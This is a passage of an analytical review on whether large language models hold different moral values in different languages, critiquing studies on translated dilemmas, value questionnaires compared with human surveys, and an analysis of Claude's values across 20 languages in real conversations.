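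The same example shows what can go wrong even when the answers are readable. Someone explains that they have stopped exercising with their trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself. In English, the model called this a fair reason. In Arabic, it rejected the explanation, saying that the trainer could no longer train people effectively and that continuing with her was pointless. In Russian, it accepted the explanation, but because the break might show she was inefficient. The model misunderstood the story in both Arabic and Russian, but this changed its verdict only in Arabic.

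Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot be the main cause of the differences, partly because models also did best in English on the dilemmas that needed no translation. But those dilemmas differ between languages, so the Hindi ones may be harder. They also converted samples of the translated stories into numerical representations of their meaning, and found that the versions of each story were close together. This check would catch a badly wrong translation, but probably not a single loaded phrase like the Chinese "lies flat".

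English and Russian both averaged just over 0.5 and Chinese averaged 0.46, even though the Chinese collection should have given Chinese an advantage. Guessing would score about 0.5 if right and wrong actions were equally common, so we can learn little about any of the languages from these figures.

Counting how often verdicts change between languages doesn't require human answers. On the collections translated from English, the models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish on 18 percent of items, in Russian on 20 percent and in Chinese on 21 percent. In the trolley experiments of Jin and colleagues, models gave different answers to two wordings of the same story in the same language about 19 percent of the time. Those experiments used different models and stories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the variation between these four languages could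 come from wording alone.

### Duty-based reasoning in Hindi

The most interesting result for our question is that Qwen 3.5 27B gave different kinds of reasons in Hindi than in five other languages. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score Qwen's written explanations on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarian reasoning had the largest share in the five languages, at 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, duty-based reasoning had the largest share, at 0.38, and reasoning about care and relationships was also prominent.

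Farid and colleagues note that this fits earlier research on the importance of duty and community in South Asia. A stronger claim would be that the Hindi words for duty express a different concept, as "dharma" does in Sanskrit. There is little evidence for either claim.

All the explanations came from one model, which scored only 0.34 on the native Hindi dilemmas. An expert checked the AI judge's framework scores for 40 explanations, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi, but nobody checked the scores in the other four languages. The judge's scores differed from the expert's by 0.07 on average in English and by 0.14 in Hindi. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of texts, but 20 texts are too few to rule out a consistent bias, such as scoring Hindi texts too high on duty, which would remain in the averages.

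The instructions also influenced the reasoning. Several of the tests name an ethical theory in the prompt. One tells the model in Hindi that it is an expert in utilitarian ethics, and another explains that deontology is about duties and rules. A model given such instructions will naturally mention the theory. The effect would be the same in all six languages if the model did equally well on every test in every language, but its Hindi scores varied greatly between tests. If it produced fewer usable explanations on the utilitarian test in Hindi, for example, appeals to duty would make up a larger share of its Hindi explanations even if its reasoning hadn't changed.

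The judge's definition of duty-based reasoning is also too broad to identify a Hindi concept. It mentions Kant and covers any emphasis on moral rules or duties regardless of the consequences. It would include both an explanation that a son must support his father because he is his son and one that everyone must keep their promises. A single score cannot distinguish the first, which resembles the duties of one's station that "dharma" can mean, from the second, which is closer to Kant.

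In a separate analysis, Farid and colleagues used a list of English words scored for how strongly each one signals care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. They translated the list by machine, checked it by translating it back into English, and had native speakers review doubtful entries. On this measure, explanations in Hindi contained fewer moral signals than those in other languages. The Hindi explanations may have had less moral content, or they may have used moral words that are missing from the list because no English entry led to them.

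A direct test would be to give a model the same dilemma in Hindi several times, each time with a different word for duty, such as "kartavya" (duty), "dharma" or "zimmedari" (responsibility), and once with none of them. If the model reasoned from duty only when the prompt used some of these words, vocabulary would be a good explanation for the difference. If it did so even when asked only what the man should do, the difference would more likely lie in the model's priorities.

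### Do the verdicts follow human values?

A model might disagree with a community on many cases and still weigh moral concerns in roughly the same way. Farid and colleagues looked for this in two ways, both using regression, which estimates how each concern is related to the verdict, holding the others constant.

They first used the translated word list to measure which concerns each story mentioned, and compared the results with 264,897 verdicts on the translated dilemmas. In English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, models were more likely to permit an act when the story contained more words about care. In Hindi, they were more likely to permit it when the story contained more words about loyalty, and less likely when it contained more words about purity.

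For the native dilemmas, the researchers instead tested whether people's own values predicted the models' choices. They took these values from the revised moral foundations questionnaire, which the people who judged the dilemmas had also filled in. Scores for care did not predict the models' choices in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the scores did.

Fairness shows how unstable these relationships are:

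| | Words about fairness in the story | Fairness scores of the people who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| English | Positive | Negative |
| Spanish | Negative | Positive |

If models valued fairness more in English than in Spanish, the two analyses should at least agree on that. They point in opposite directions.

The two analyses may differ partly because they measure different things. A story full of words about fairness may describe a fair act or an unfair one. In the second analysis, the models chose between action A and action B, so a positive number has a moral meaning only if the actions are in a consistent order. The researchers also combined equality and proportionality into a single fairness score. If a dilemma requires choosing between equal shares and earned ones, people who care about equality and people who care about proportionality will move that score in opposite directions.

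Chance could also explain some of the results. The second analysis tests 30 relationships, one for each of five concerns in each of six languages, and one or two would normally look significant even if none were real. Farid and colleagues report four. The data support their conclusion that the models' verdicts don't reliably reflect the values of the communities that speak each language. The results don't show that models have distinct moral priorities in each language, because a real shift in priorities should appear whichever way one measures it.

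### Stories that leave the facts open

Whether it is wrong to pay a bribe may depend on whether the courts work. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether such differences in institutions explain why models' moral judgments differ between languages. People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes more forgivingly, and a model that learns from their writing could adopt the same attitude. The languages ranged from Danish, spoken in one of the least corrupt countries in the world, to Bengali. The others were Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai and Indonesian.

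In one story, a police officer stops a driver and claims that he ran a red light. The driver is certain he did not. The officer offers to settle the matter for a small payment, and the driver pays. The study's main experiment used three kinds of story:

- In the 15 explicit stories, the institutions clearly fail. The driver knows that contesting such a charge is slow, expensive and rarely successful.
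- The 15 ambiguous stories describe the same situations but leave the outcome open. Some drivers who contest the charge succeed and others do not.
- The nine control stories are about private life, such as pretending to be ill to avoid a friend's party.

Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 5. For each story, Powdthavee calculated the average rating in each of the nine languages, then the standard deviation of those averages to measure how much the ratings differed between languages.

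This averaged 0.18 points across the ambiguous stories and 0.15 across the explicit ones. The difference was in the predicted direction but missed the significance threshold that the study had set in advance (p = 0.086). A difference at least this large would occur about 9 percent of the time if ambiguity had no effect. In a secondary comparison, the ambiguous stories varied significantly more than the control stories (p = 0.007).

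An earlier experiment by Powdthavee makes even the second result less convincing. It used only explicit and control stories, and the control stories varied by 0.20 points, more than the ambiguous ones did later. The stories and models changed somewhat between the experiments, but ambiguity seems to matter only when the ambiguous stories are compared with the later control stories. Each control story also had two versions in every language, one translated literally and one more naturally, while each ambiguous story had only a literal version, so a single odd word could affect the ambiguous averages more.

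All these differences are small. In the earlier experiment, language accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in 48,128 ratings, so switching languages hardly made the models harsher or more lenient overall. Ratings for two of the ambiguous stories about favouring relatives or friends varied across languages by less than 0.05 points, while those for the ambiguous version of the traffic officer's story varied by 0.34.

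Powdthavee compared every pair of languages to test whether institutions explain the differences. For each pair, Powdthavee measured how far apart the countries were on three published indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, and how far apart the models' verdicts were, based on the ratings. If institutions explain the differences, the two distances should rise together, but in the ambiguous stories the correlation was only 0.16 (p = 0.206).

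The correlation rose to 0.52 (p = 0.033) when Powdthavee left out Chinese, in which the models' verdicts were close to the Danish ones despite the large difference between the countries' institutions. Possible reasons to treat Chinese as an exception include the Western leaning that other researchers have found in models' Mandarin answers. But Powdthavee decided to exclude it after collecting the data, and with nine languages, removing the one that fits worst will often improve a correlation. Hindi also fits poorly, since the models were most permissive in Hindi although Bengali had the lowest corruption score. Powdthavee treats the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for future research.

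Powdthavee suggests that naming a failed institution triggers the same trained response in every language, which hides the differences. However, the ambiguous version of the traffic story also mentions a formal channel for complaints and an officer who wants money. A simpler explanation is that the model has to guess how well the courts work when the story is ambiguous, and the language is a clue to the country. If so, the model would be applying one rule to different assumed facts, as with the couple in the shower.

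One result counts against both explanations. The models' average ratings were about the same whether a story made the failure explicit or left it open. If the models treated failing courts as an excuse for a bribe, their ratings should have been more lenient in stories where the courts explicitly fail.

The clearest difference was that DeepSeek rated the acts in the institutional stories as less acceptable than the Western models did when the stories were in Mandarin. It did not do this for Mandarin stories about private life, and the gap on institutional stories was much smaller in English. This pattern fits a developer that has trained its model to be cautious about corruption and protest in Chinese, and it has little to do with what Chinese words mean.

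### Failures to help

The invented question about the rich man and his poor brother is about whether someone owes help. Nair, Gressel and Achuthan studied how models judge failures to help in *"Sorry, Can't Help You"* (2026). According to Farid and colleagues' summary, they found that language significantly affected how models categorized the same helping scenarios across ten languages.

This bears on duty, because judging a failure to help means deciding whether the person owed help. But a change of category is weak evidence of a change of values, because the category labels are translated too, and a label can change while the opinion stays the same, as the Beijing students' answers about killing suggest. A model could label the rich brother's failure to help a broken obligation in one language and mere unkindness in another, yet advise him in both to pay his brother's rent. If it advised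 him to pay in one language and to keep his money in the other, the difference would be about duty itself.

### What a translated dilemma can test

Translated dilemmas are most informative when the words in the question mean the same thing in each language. "Which group should the car save?" comes close, because words for boys, old men and dogs translate well. If a model reliably saved the boy in English and the old man in Korean, across many wordings and regardless of which option came first, that would be good evidence that its values differ between the two languages. A question about whether an excuse is "reasonable" or a punishment is "deserved" cannot provide such evidence without follow-up questions, because the translated word may set a different standard.

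A translation keeps the events of a story the same but not necessarily its setting, so it would help to name the place in every version. If the story of the traffic officer takes place in Copenhagen in both Danish and Bengali, the model no longer has to guess how the courts work, and any remaining difference needs another explanation. Vida and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which the prompt tells the model that it is a car in a particular country. Varying the country and the language separately would show which of them the model responds to. It would not separate the input language from the reasoning language, as Li and colleagues' mixed conditions are meant to do.

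Translating dilemmas from English also limits which disagreements an experiment can find. Stories written for English-speaking psychologists are about lying, stealing and runaway trolleys. They are unlikely to cover whether a son may cut his hair soon after his father's death, or whether an older brother owes more than a younger one. A model could give matching answers to every translated English dilemma and still differ between English and Hindi on questions like these. Dilemmas originally written in each language include such questions, but researchers can't directly compare answers to different stories. The most useful collection would therefore start with stories from several languages and translate each into all the others.

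## Value questionnaires compared with human populations

Survey researchers have asked people in dozens of languages the same questions about right and wrong. If a model answers those questions in the same languages, we can check whether its answers in Polish roughly match those of Poles. One might expect them to match if the model learned its Polish from Polish writers.

A model can use a language's words correctly without its answers matching the opinions of that language's speakers, so a poor match would not violate folk consistency. But if a model's answers varied across languages the way people's opinions do, that would be good evidence that it had learned a separate set of values for each language.

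### Thirteen questions about what can be justified

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, made this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They chose 13 questions worded identically in the World Values Survey and the similar European Values Study. Respondents rate how far an act can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The acts include cheating on taxes, taking bribes, divorce, abortion, suicide and political violence.

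The model answered each question ten times in every language, in the wording of the survey's own questionnaires, and the researchers averaged its answers. Where interviewers had used several languages in a country, the model's score for that country was a weighted average. Canada's, for example, was 77 percent English and 23 percent French. The distance between two countries was:

distance = √{[(difference on question 1)² + … + (difference on question 13)²] / 13}

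Vicario and colleagues calculated these distances separately from people's answers and from the model's. The model's answers changed with the language, but languages with similar answers were often unrelated. Its answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were generally closer together in the model's answers than in people's. Countries within each group were slightly farther apart, except those that share a language.

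An invented example shows how a model's answers can vary with the language and still lose most of the diversity between countries:

| | Divorce, people | Divorce, model | Bribery, people | Bribery, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Country B | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Country C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The model rates divorce differently in each language. But on these two questions, people in countries A and C differ by √[(6² + 2²) / 2], or about 4.5 points, while the model's answers in those countries' languages differ by only √[(1² + 0²) / 2], or about 0.7 points. The model's ratings also don't follow people's opinions, since it is most accepting of divorce in the language of country B, whose people are in the middle on divorce.

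In the real data, the model condemned bribery, tax fraud and similar acts almost completely in every language. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex stayed near the Western range. Vicario and colleagues write in one place that the model was more restrictive on these subjects than people outside the West, but the rest of their analysis implies that it was more permissive than most non-Western populations, because Western respondents accept these acts more than others do.

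Political violence was the exception to the convergence. People condemn it nearly everywhere, but the model was generally more permissive, and its answers varied more between countries than people's did. The researchers suggest that the answers depend on what kind of violence the model associates with the term. For example, it could be rating a scuffle at a demonstration in one language and an assassination in another.

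The model may seem severe about bribes partly because each country's answers are averaged. If 80 percent of a country's people answer 1 and the rest answer 6, the country's average is 2. A model that always answers 1 agrees with the majority but looks stricter than the country.

The design also guarantees some loss of diversity. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve countries and territories, including Mexico and Argentina, and only Arabic in seven. The model has one set of answers per language, so the distances between countries within each group are zero regardless of what the model has learned. Kenya's score is 86 percent English, so it depends little on the model's answers in Swahili. But shared languages can't explain most of the convergence between Western and other countries, because most of those country pairs have different languages.

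A more serious gap is that the researchers used only one wording of each question per language, so they had no baseline for how much paraphrasing alone changes the answers. Some of the variation between languages may be only an effect of wording.

### Secular and liberal answers in six languages

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) found much more uniform answers. For the online magazine The Argument, she put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. She paid translators to translate the questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi and Spanish, and asked each model every question three times per language.

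In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's and that men are better suited to leadership. When they were willing to answer, they typically strongly agreed that people who dress or act as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. Only 12 percent of World Values Survey respondents strongly agree. Some questions were requests for advice. In one, a woman asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her during an argument, and every model told her in every language that it was not.

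DeepSeek was an exception on one subject, protest. In one prompt, a user wants to attend a protest against new labour laws, but his sister thinks it is dangerous. DeepSeek helped him reassure her in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to dissuade him, for example by suggesting lawful petitions. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting without this reluctance when answering in Chinese, so DeepSeek's training is a more likely cause than the Chinese language.

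Piper concluded that people are too quick to see culture in what is often random variation. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT chose good manners, independence and hard work in Chinese, but tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. The importance of manners and diligence in Chinese texts might seem to explain this difference, but DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when Piper asked it in Chinese.

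The test provides little evidence about religious belief, because in every language the models typically declined to take a position on the existence of God or on abortion. "Secular" therefore describes their answers on family and gender better than any view about God. On less sensitive questions, they sometimes refused in English and French, and less often in Spanish, but generally answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. A model that refuses in English and answers in Hindi may have the same stance in both languages but state it only in Hindi.

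In another set of questionnaires, religion does produce the largest difference between languages. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 777 questions in eight languages. One scale measures how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. In Arabic, the models scored higher on it than in English, by an average of 20.2 percent of the maximum, which would be 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Their scores for interest in religious activities rose by only 6.7 percent. Arabic speakers mention God in many everyday phrases, so the models may have picked up a way of talking more than a belief.

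Piper welcomes the uniformity she found, because she thinks a model that favours sons' education in some languages would be wrong in those languages. Vicario and colleagues describe the tendency towards Western answers as moral homogenization. Both positions are consistent with the data. They differ over whether a model *should* share the opinions of the people it talks to, which a comparison with survey data can't settle.

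### Moral foundations in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the revised moral foundations questionnaire of Atari and colleagues to four models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. Each model rated how well each of 36 statements described it, from 1 to 5, and completed the questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages.

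Scores differed significantly between languages, and the effect of language varied by model. Aksoy compared English, French, Spanish and Russian, which the study treats as Western, with Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese. All four models gave purity higher scores in the Western languages. Human populations show roughly the opposite pattern, with people in Western nations endorsing purity least.

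The models' other scores complicate this. The last two columns average Aksoy's figures for all six foundations:

| | Purity, Western languages | Purity, other languages | All six, Western languages | All six, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.47 | 3.21 | 3.66 | 3.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.37 | 3.06 | 3.73 | 3.28 |
| Mistral NeMo | 2.84 | 2.60 | 3.22 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.79 | 2.60 | 3.26 | 2.81 |

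Three of the models gave higher scores to almost everything in the Western languages, which may only mean that they pick high numbers more readily in those languages. A change in which moral considerations a model weighs most should appear in its scores relative to its own average. Mistral NeMo's purity score was 0.38 below its average in the Western languages but only 0.17 below it in the others, so purity mattered relatively more in the non-Western languages, as it does among people. The same is true of GPT-3.5 and Llama, but not of GPT-4o mini.

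Even the relative scores are rough evidence, because a group that combines Japanese with Arabic doesn't correspond to any one culture. Statistical significance doesn't help much either, because with so many repetitions, GPT-3.5's scores of 2.66 and 2.74 for equality count as significantly different even though the gap is too small to notice in practice.

Aksoy also compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. Both GPT models were generally closer to people than the two smaller models, and the fit was most consistent in English and worse in Arabic and Japanese. GPT-4o mini's loyalty scores did not differ significantly from people's when Aksoy combined the languages, but scores that are too high in one language and too low in another can cancel out in a combined average.

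Poor knowledge of other populations could contribute to such mismatches. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others. But estimating what people value is a different task from answering for oneself, so a model could accurately estimate how much Egyptians care about purity and still give purity a low score in its own answers.

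### The morals of stories

Questionnaires offer only fixed answers. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) instead asked people and models to write the moral of a story. They machine-translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, so that every summary was available in all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, giving 588 morals in total. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models also wrote morals, with instructions to respond as a native speaker from the relevant country.

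The researchers measured how similar the morals were in meaning and found that GPT-4o's and Gemini's were closer to a typical human moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. But the larger models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

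Wu and Piper interpret this as cultural flattening, but language made little difference in their human data. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Writing in the same language raised this by only 0.011, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). So almost all the human variety was between individuals. One person fluent in 14 languages might also draw much the same lesson from a story every time. The models clearly lack the variety of a crowd of readers, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that they lack variety between cultures.

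When Wu and Piper wrote the instructions in the language of the story as well, the morals Gemini drew from the stories varied more across languages, but GPT-4o's became even more alike. This suggests that the language of a question may not be enough to bring out local values.

### Why some studies find large differences

The sharpest disagreement is about Chinese and English. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT's answers were more interdependent in Chinese, with more weight on relationships with others, and more independent in English. Its answers were also more holistic in Chinese, with more weight on context. A reply, *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025), tested more models on more questions and found that language had minimal effect. It concludes that the original pattern came from particular models and tasks.

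The type of question explains part of the wider gap. The models Piper tested gave nearly the same answers across languages when they could only agree or disagree, and differed more on open-ended questions. Developers have trained models to give firm answers on subjects such as domestic violence, and those answers seem to carry over between languages. A story about wealthy parents and a paternity test has no such standard answer, so a small influence can change the model's judgment. A model may therefore give answers that support daughters' education in every language, but judge a family dispute differently when the language changes.

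Newer models may also be more consistent, as Piper suspected. When she used Claude's chat window, she noticed that it reasoned in English before answering in another language, which could make its answers more alike across languages. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the ChatGPT-4o she used belongs to the same generation as the GPT-4o mini that Vicario and colleagues tested. Even the newest models in these studies are more than a year old, so none of the results describes current models directly.

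Much of the remaining gap depends on what researchers compare a difference with. Xie and colleagues emphasize that scores in other languages differed from English by 5 to 20.2 percent on 43 of their 112 scales, but the differences stayed below 5 percent on the other 69. They also compared seven languages with English on each scale, which gave 784 chances for a large difference to appear. Vicario and colleagues found clear variation when they compared the model's answers with one another, but convergence when they compared them with people's answers.

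*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that, on nearly all of its six cultural dimensions, the models' scores for every country were close together near the middle of the scale, while real national scores were more spread out. Using the country's own language usually improved the match, but the models' scores varied so little that even a real improvement can leave most of the human diversity missing.

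Personality tests allow a similar comparison outside morality. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* describes a Chinese team's study in Royal Society Open Science, in which five chatbots took a 60-question personality test 30 times in English and Chinese. Several chatbots' profiles changed with the language. According to RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), however, the profiles did not match the way of thinking in the countries where the chatbots were developed.

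### Objections to questionnaires for models

Changing a survey's format shifts people's answers a little, but it can shift models' answers by more than countries differ from one another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the average human answers across 15 countries.

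If a model leans towards the first option equally in English and in Hindi, the lean cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. But the lean may be stronger in a language the model performs less well in, and then it will look like a difference in values. It also doesn't cancel out when we compare the model with people, who don't share it.

Forced choice can create preferences that a model would otherwise not express. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. The forced answers may still reveal a slight leaning, which might matter if the model had to choose. A neutral option can also hide a stance, because a model trained to seem impartial may pick it whatever it would otherwise say.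 Asking both with and without a neutral option is therefore more informative than using only one format.

Refusals cause a related problem. With the plain questionnaires, Xie and colleagues got usable answers to only 70 percent of questions on average, and to 50 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Aksoy prevented refusals by forbidding the models to explain themselves or to use words such as "cannot" and "however". The data are therefore complete, but they include answers that a model would normally have qualified or withheld. Leaving out refusals also distorts the comparison if a model refuses more often in some languages than in others, because the remaining questions then differ between languages.

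Some critics doubt that these questionnaires measure the same thing in models as in people. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of criticism of personality tests. A person who says that a statement about loyalty describes them well is summing up years of behaviour towards friends and family, whereas a model has no such history to report. Even if a questionnaire has measurement invariance among people, meaning that its items work the same way in each language, it may not have it among models. The best defence of questionnaires is to treat the score only as a stance on the questions themselves and to check separately whether it predicts the model's advice.

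Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in narrow cases, and their own tests were also limited. They recommend that researchers who survey models commit to a method in advance, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result. They also recommend that other researchers then try to overturn the finding by changing the format.

Whatever the question format, a language can be shared by countries with different views. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid or La Paz, and a single answer can't match public opinion in both. Researchers can name the country in the prompt, but then they are testing whether the model can imitate its people, which models do poorly. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers differed from human answers almost twice as much as different countries' answers differed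 from one another, even with an optimized prompt.

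## Values observed in real conversations

People ask chatbots to improve a job application or help them deal with an angry brother, but rarely to rate bribery on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers to these everyday requests give some considerations more weight than others. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares such answers in the 20 languages that people use most on Claude.ai.

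### From conversations to scores

The list of values came from an earlier project, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which had Claude name the values in 308,210 conversations. The project defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". If Claude suggests using the job to learn new skills, it might be "professional growth". The project produced 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23 percent of the conversations, while others, such as "filial piety", were rare.

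To compare languages, Anthropic's researchers first grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They then sampled 309,815 anonymized conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. The sample drew equally on three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

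Equal numbers matter because the models differ. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest of the three. It is also the default free model, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. If Hindi speakers used the free model more than Russian speakers did, a simple random sample would have made Claude look warmer in Hindi for that reason alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers used a statistical technique called dimensionality reduction to find which values tend to occur together. For instance, Sonnet often labelled "warm" answers "encouraging" as well, and less often "rigorous". A single number can describe roughly where an answer lies between warmth and rigor. The researchers kept four such scales, or axes.

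The researchers also controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values. If Hindi speakers often wanted help with wedding speeches and Russian speakers with contracts, Claude's answers would be warmer in Hindi even if it treated everyone alike. The controls are meant to remove such differences.

### What differed between languages

These are the languages in which Anthropic found Claude leaning furthest towards each end of an axis:

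| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating what the user wants: Arabic | Guarding against risk and harm: English |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement and care: Hindi, Arabic | Accuracy and precision: English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining at length: English | Doing only what the user asked: Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Admitting errors and uncertainty: Dutch | Giving a polished, confident result: Indonesian |

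Claude varied most between languages in how much it favored warmth over rigor and candor over execution. In Hindi and Arabic, its answers contained more polite phrases, jokes and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

Listing the languages at the extremes can make differences look larger than they are, because one of the 20 will always come first. Anthropic's written results rank the languages without saying how far apart they are, but they do give the size of the differences between the three models. The widest gap between models was on deference or caution, where Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. (A standard deviation here measures how much individual conversations typically differ from the average.) If the scores follow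 a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models were identical.

If languages differ by about as much as models do, nobody could tell from one answer which language it came from, though someone who uses Claude every day might notice a difference. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, and chance would usually move the average of a sample that size by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

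### What the four axes leave out

After the controls, conversations still differ in their 339 labels, and their scores on the four axes account for about 15 percent of that remaining variation. This figure is not the share of Claude's values that language explains.

The four axes account for much more of the variation than they would if the 339 values were unrelated to one another and varied equally. In that case, any four values would account for 4/339 of the variation, or about 1.2 percent. The axes therefore describe real patterns. The effect of changing the model or the language is separate and much smaller. On the deference or caution axis, differences among the three models' averages account for about (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3, or 3 percent, of the variation in scores.

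The other 85 percent may well include the differences that matter most for moral views. Dimensionality reduction favours values that are common and occur together, such as encouragement and positivity. Huang and colleagues report that three quarters of their 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time, which would be about six conversations in a sample of 15,500. Grouping the values makes the categories larger, but "filial piety" would still have little effect on any axis. Claude could appeal to duties towards parents much more often in Chinese than in English and still have the same four scores in both.

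### Manner or moral view

Warmth and brevity are aspects of style rather than judgments about what is right. Claude could therefore be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still hold all the same views in both languages, just as a doctor can give the same diagnosis gently or bluntly.

Anthropic gives an example of how the difference might still matter. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each asked Claude to assess the same business plan, they might form different opinions of how good it is. The example is a hypothetical illustration of the researchers' averages, though The Week reports it as something they observed.

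Suppose a café's business plan assumes, without evidence, that half the customers will return every week. Suppose also that, in Russian, Claude asks where the figure comes from and points out that the café would lose money if only a quarter returned. In Hindi, Claude might respond more warmly by praising the menu, and then give the same warning in full, say only that the figure could be worth checking, or not mention the figure at all.

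All three Hindi answers could score as warmer, because an answer moves towards warmth on the axis if it contains more encouragement, fewer corrections or both. The answer with the full warning differs only in manner. If the warning is vague, the Hindi speaker may open a café that the Russian speaker would have given up. If Claude leaves the figure out, she lacks a fact that it gave to somebody else. Anthropic's description of the English and Russian answers suggests that corrections and requests for evidence are less common in Hindi, which would be more than a difference in tone.

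Weaker knowledge in some languages could produce the same result. In Anthropic's earlier evaluations, Claude's knowledge varied with the language. If it knows less in Hindi about how cafés fail, it will find fewer mistakes to correct, and its answers will look warmer even though its values are the same.

The same uncertainty applies to moral advice. If the parents who demanded a paternity test asked Claude about it in Hindi, it might begin by saying that it is natural to worry about a son. They could take this as approval even if Claude went on to criticize them. Claude might also judge people more leniently in Hindi while ranking the same considerations in the same order. That would be a severity shift, a change in how harshly a model judges overall. A priority shift would change which considerations matter most in its judgments, for example by putting loyalty to the family above fairness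 to the girlfriend. Scores for warmth and rigor are not evidence of a priority shift.

Other evidence suggests that Claude's moral opinions differ less between languages than its manner does. In the survey by The Argument, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly took the same positions in every language. In the conversations, the axis of deference versus caution, which is the one most concerned with preventing harm, was one of the two that varied least between languages.

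Differences in candor are harder to dismiss as differences in style. A model that admits its errors more readily in Dutch than in Indonesian is behaving more honestly in Dutch, regardless of how it would answer questions about honesty. The conversations are evidence of how Claude acts, which a moral questionnaire would not measure.

### What real use adds

Studying real conversations avoids several problems with experiments. Users bring their own questions, so the results don't depend on which dilemmas a psychologist wrote. Claude can also answer at any length and with any qualification, which forced-choice questions don't allow.

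Observation can also reveal differences that nobody thought to test. A researcher studying morality in Dutch and Indonesian would probably start with euthanasia or corruption rather than how readily a chatbot admits a mistake.

### Different users and different questions

The main weakness is that people writing in different languages did not ask the same questions. In *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a product manager for multilingual software concludes from the controls that different requests cannot explain the results. That conclusion is too strong, because controls can only remove differences that the labels record. Of two conversations labelled as feedback on a business plan, one may concern a detailed forecast and the other a few hopeful sentences. Claude has more to correct in the detailed forecast and more reason to be gentle about the hopeful sentences.

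Users also differ between languages. Many people in Delhi could write to Claude in either Hindi or English, and those who choose Hindi may be older, or may want help more with family matters than with work. Anthropic accepts that a user's age, profession and region, and subtler differences in tone, could affect Claude's values.

Tone is a particular problem because one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's distinctive habits is to mirror the user's tone and formality. If Hindi speakers write to it more warmly, it will answer more warmly, and the controls will account for this only if the labels for users' values record that warmth. In the 2025 project, the labeller recorded only values that users stated outright, so it would not have counted a friendly greeting. It found no stated values in 55 percent of conversations.

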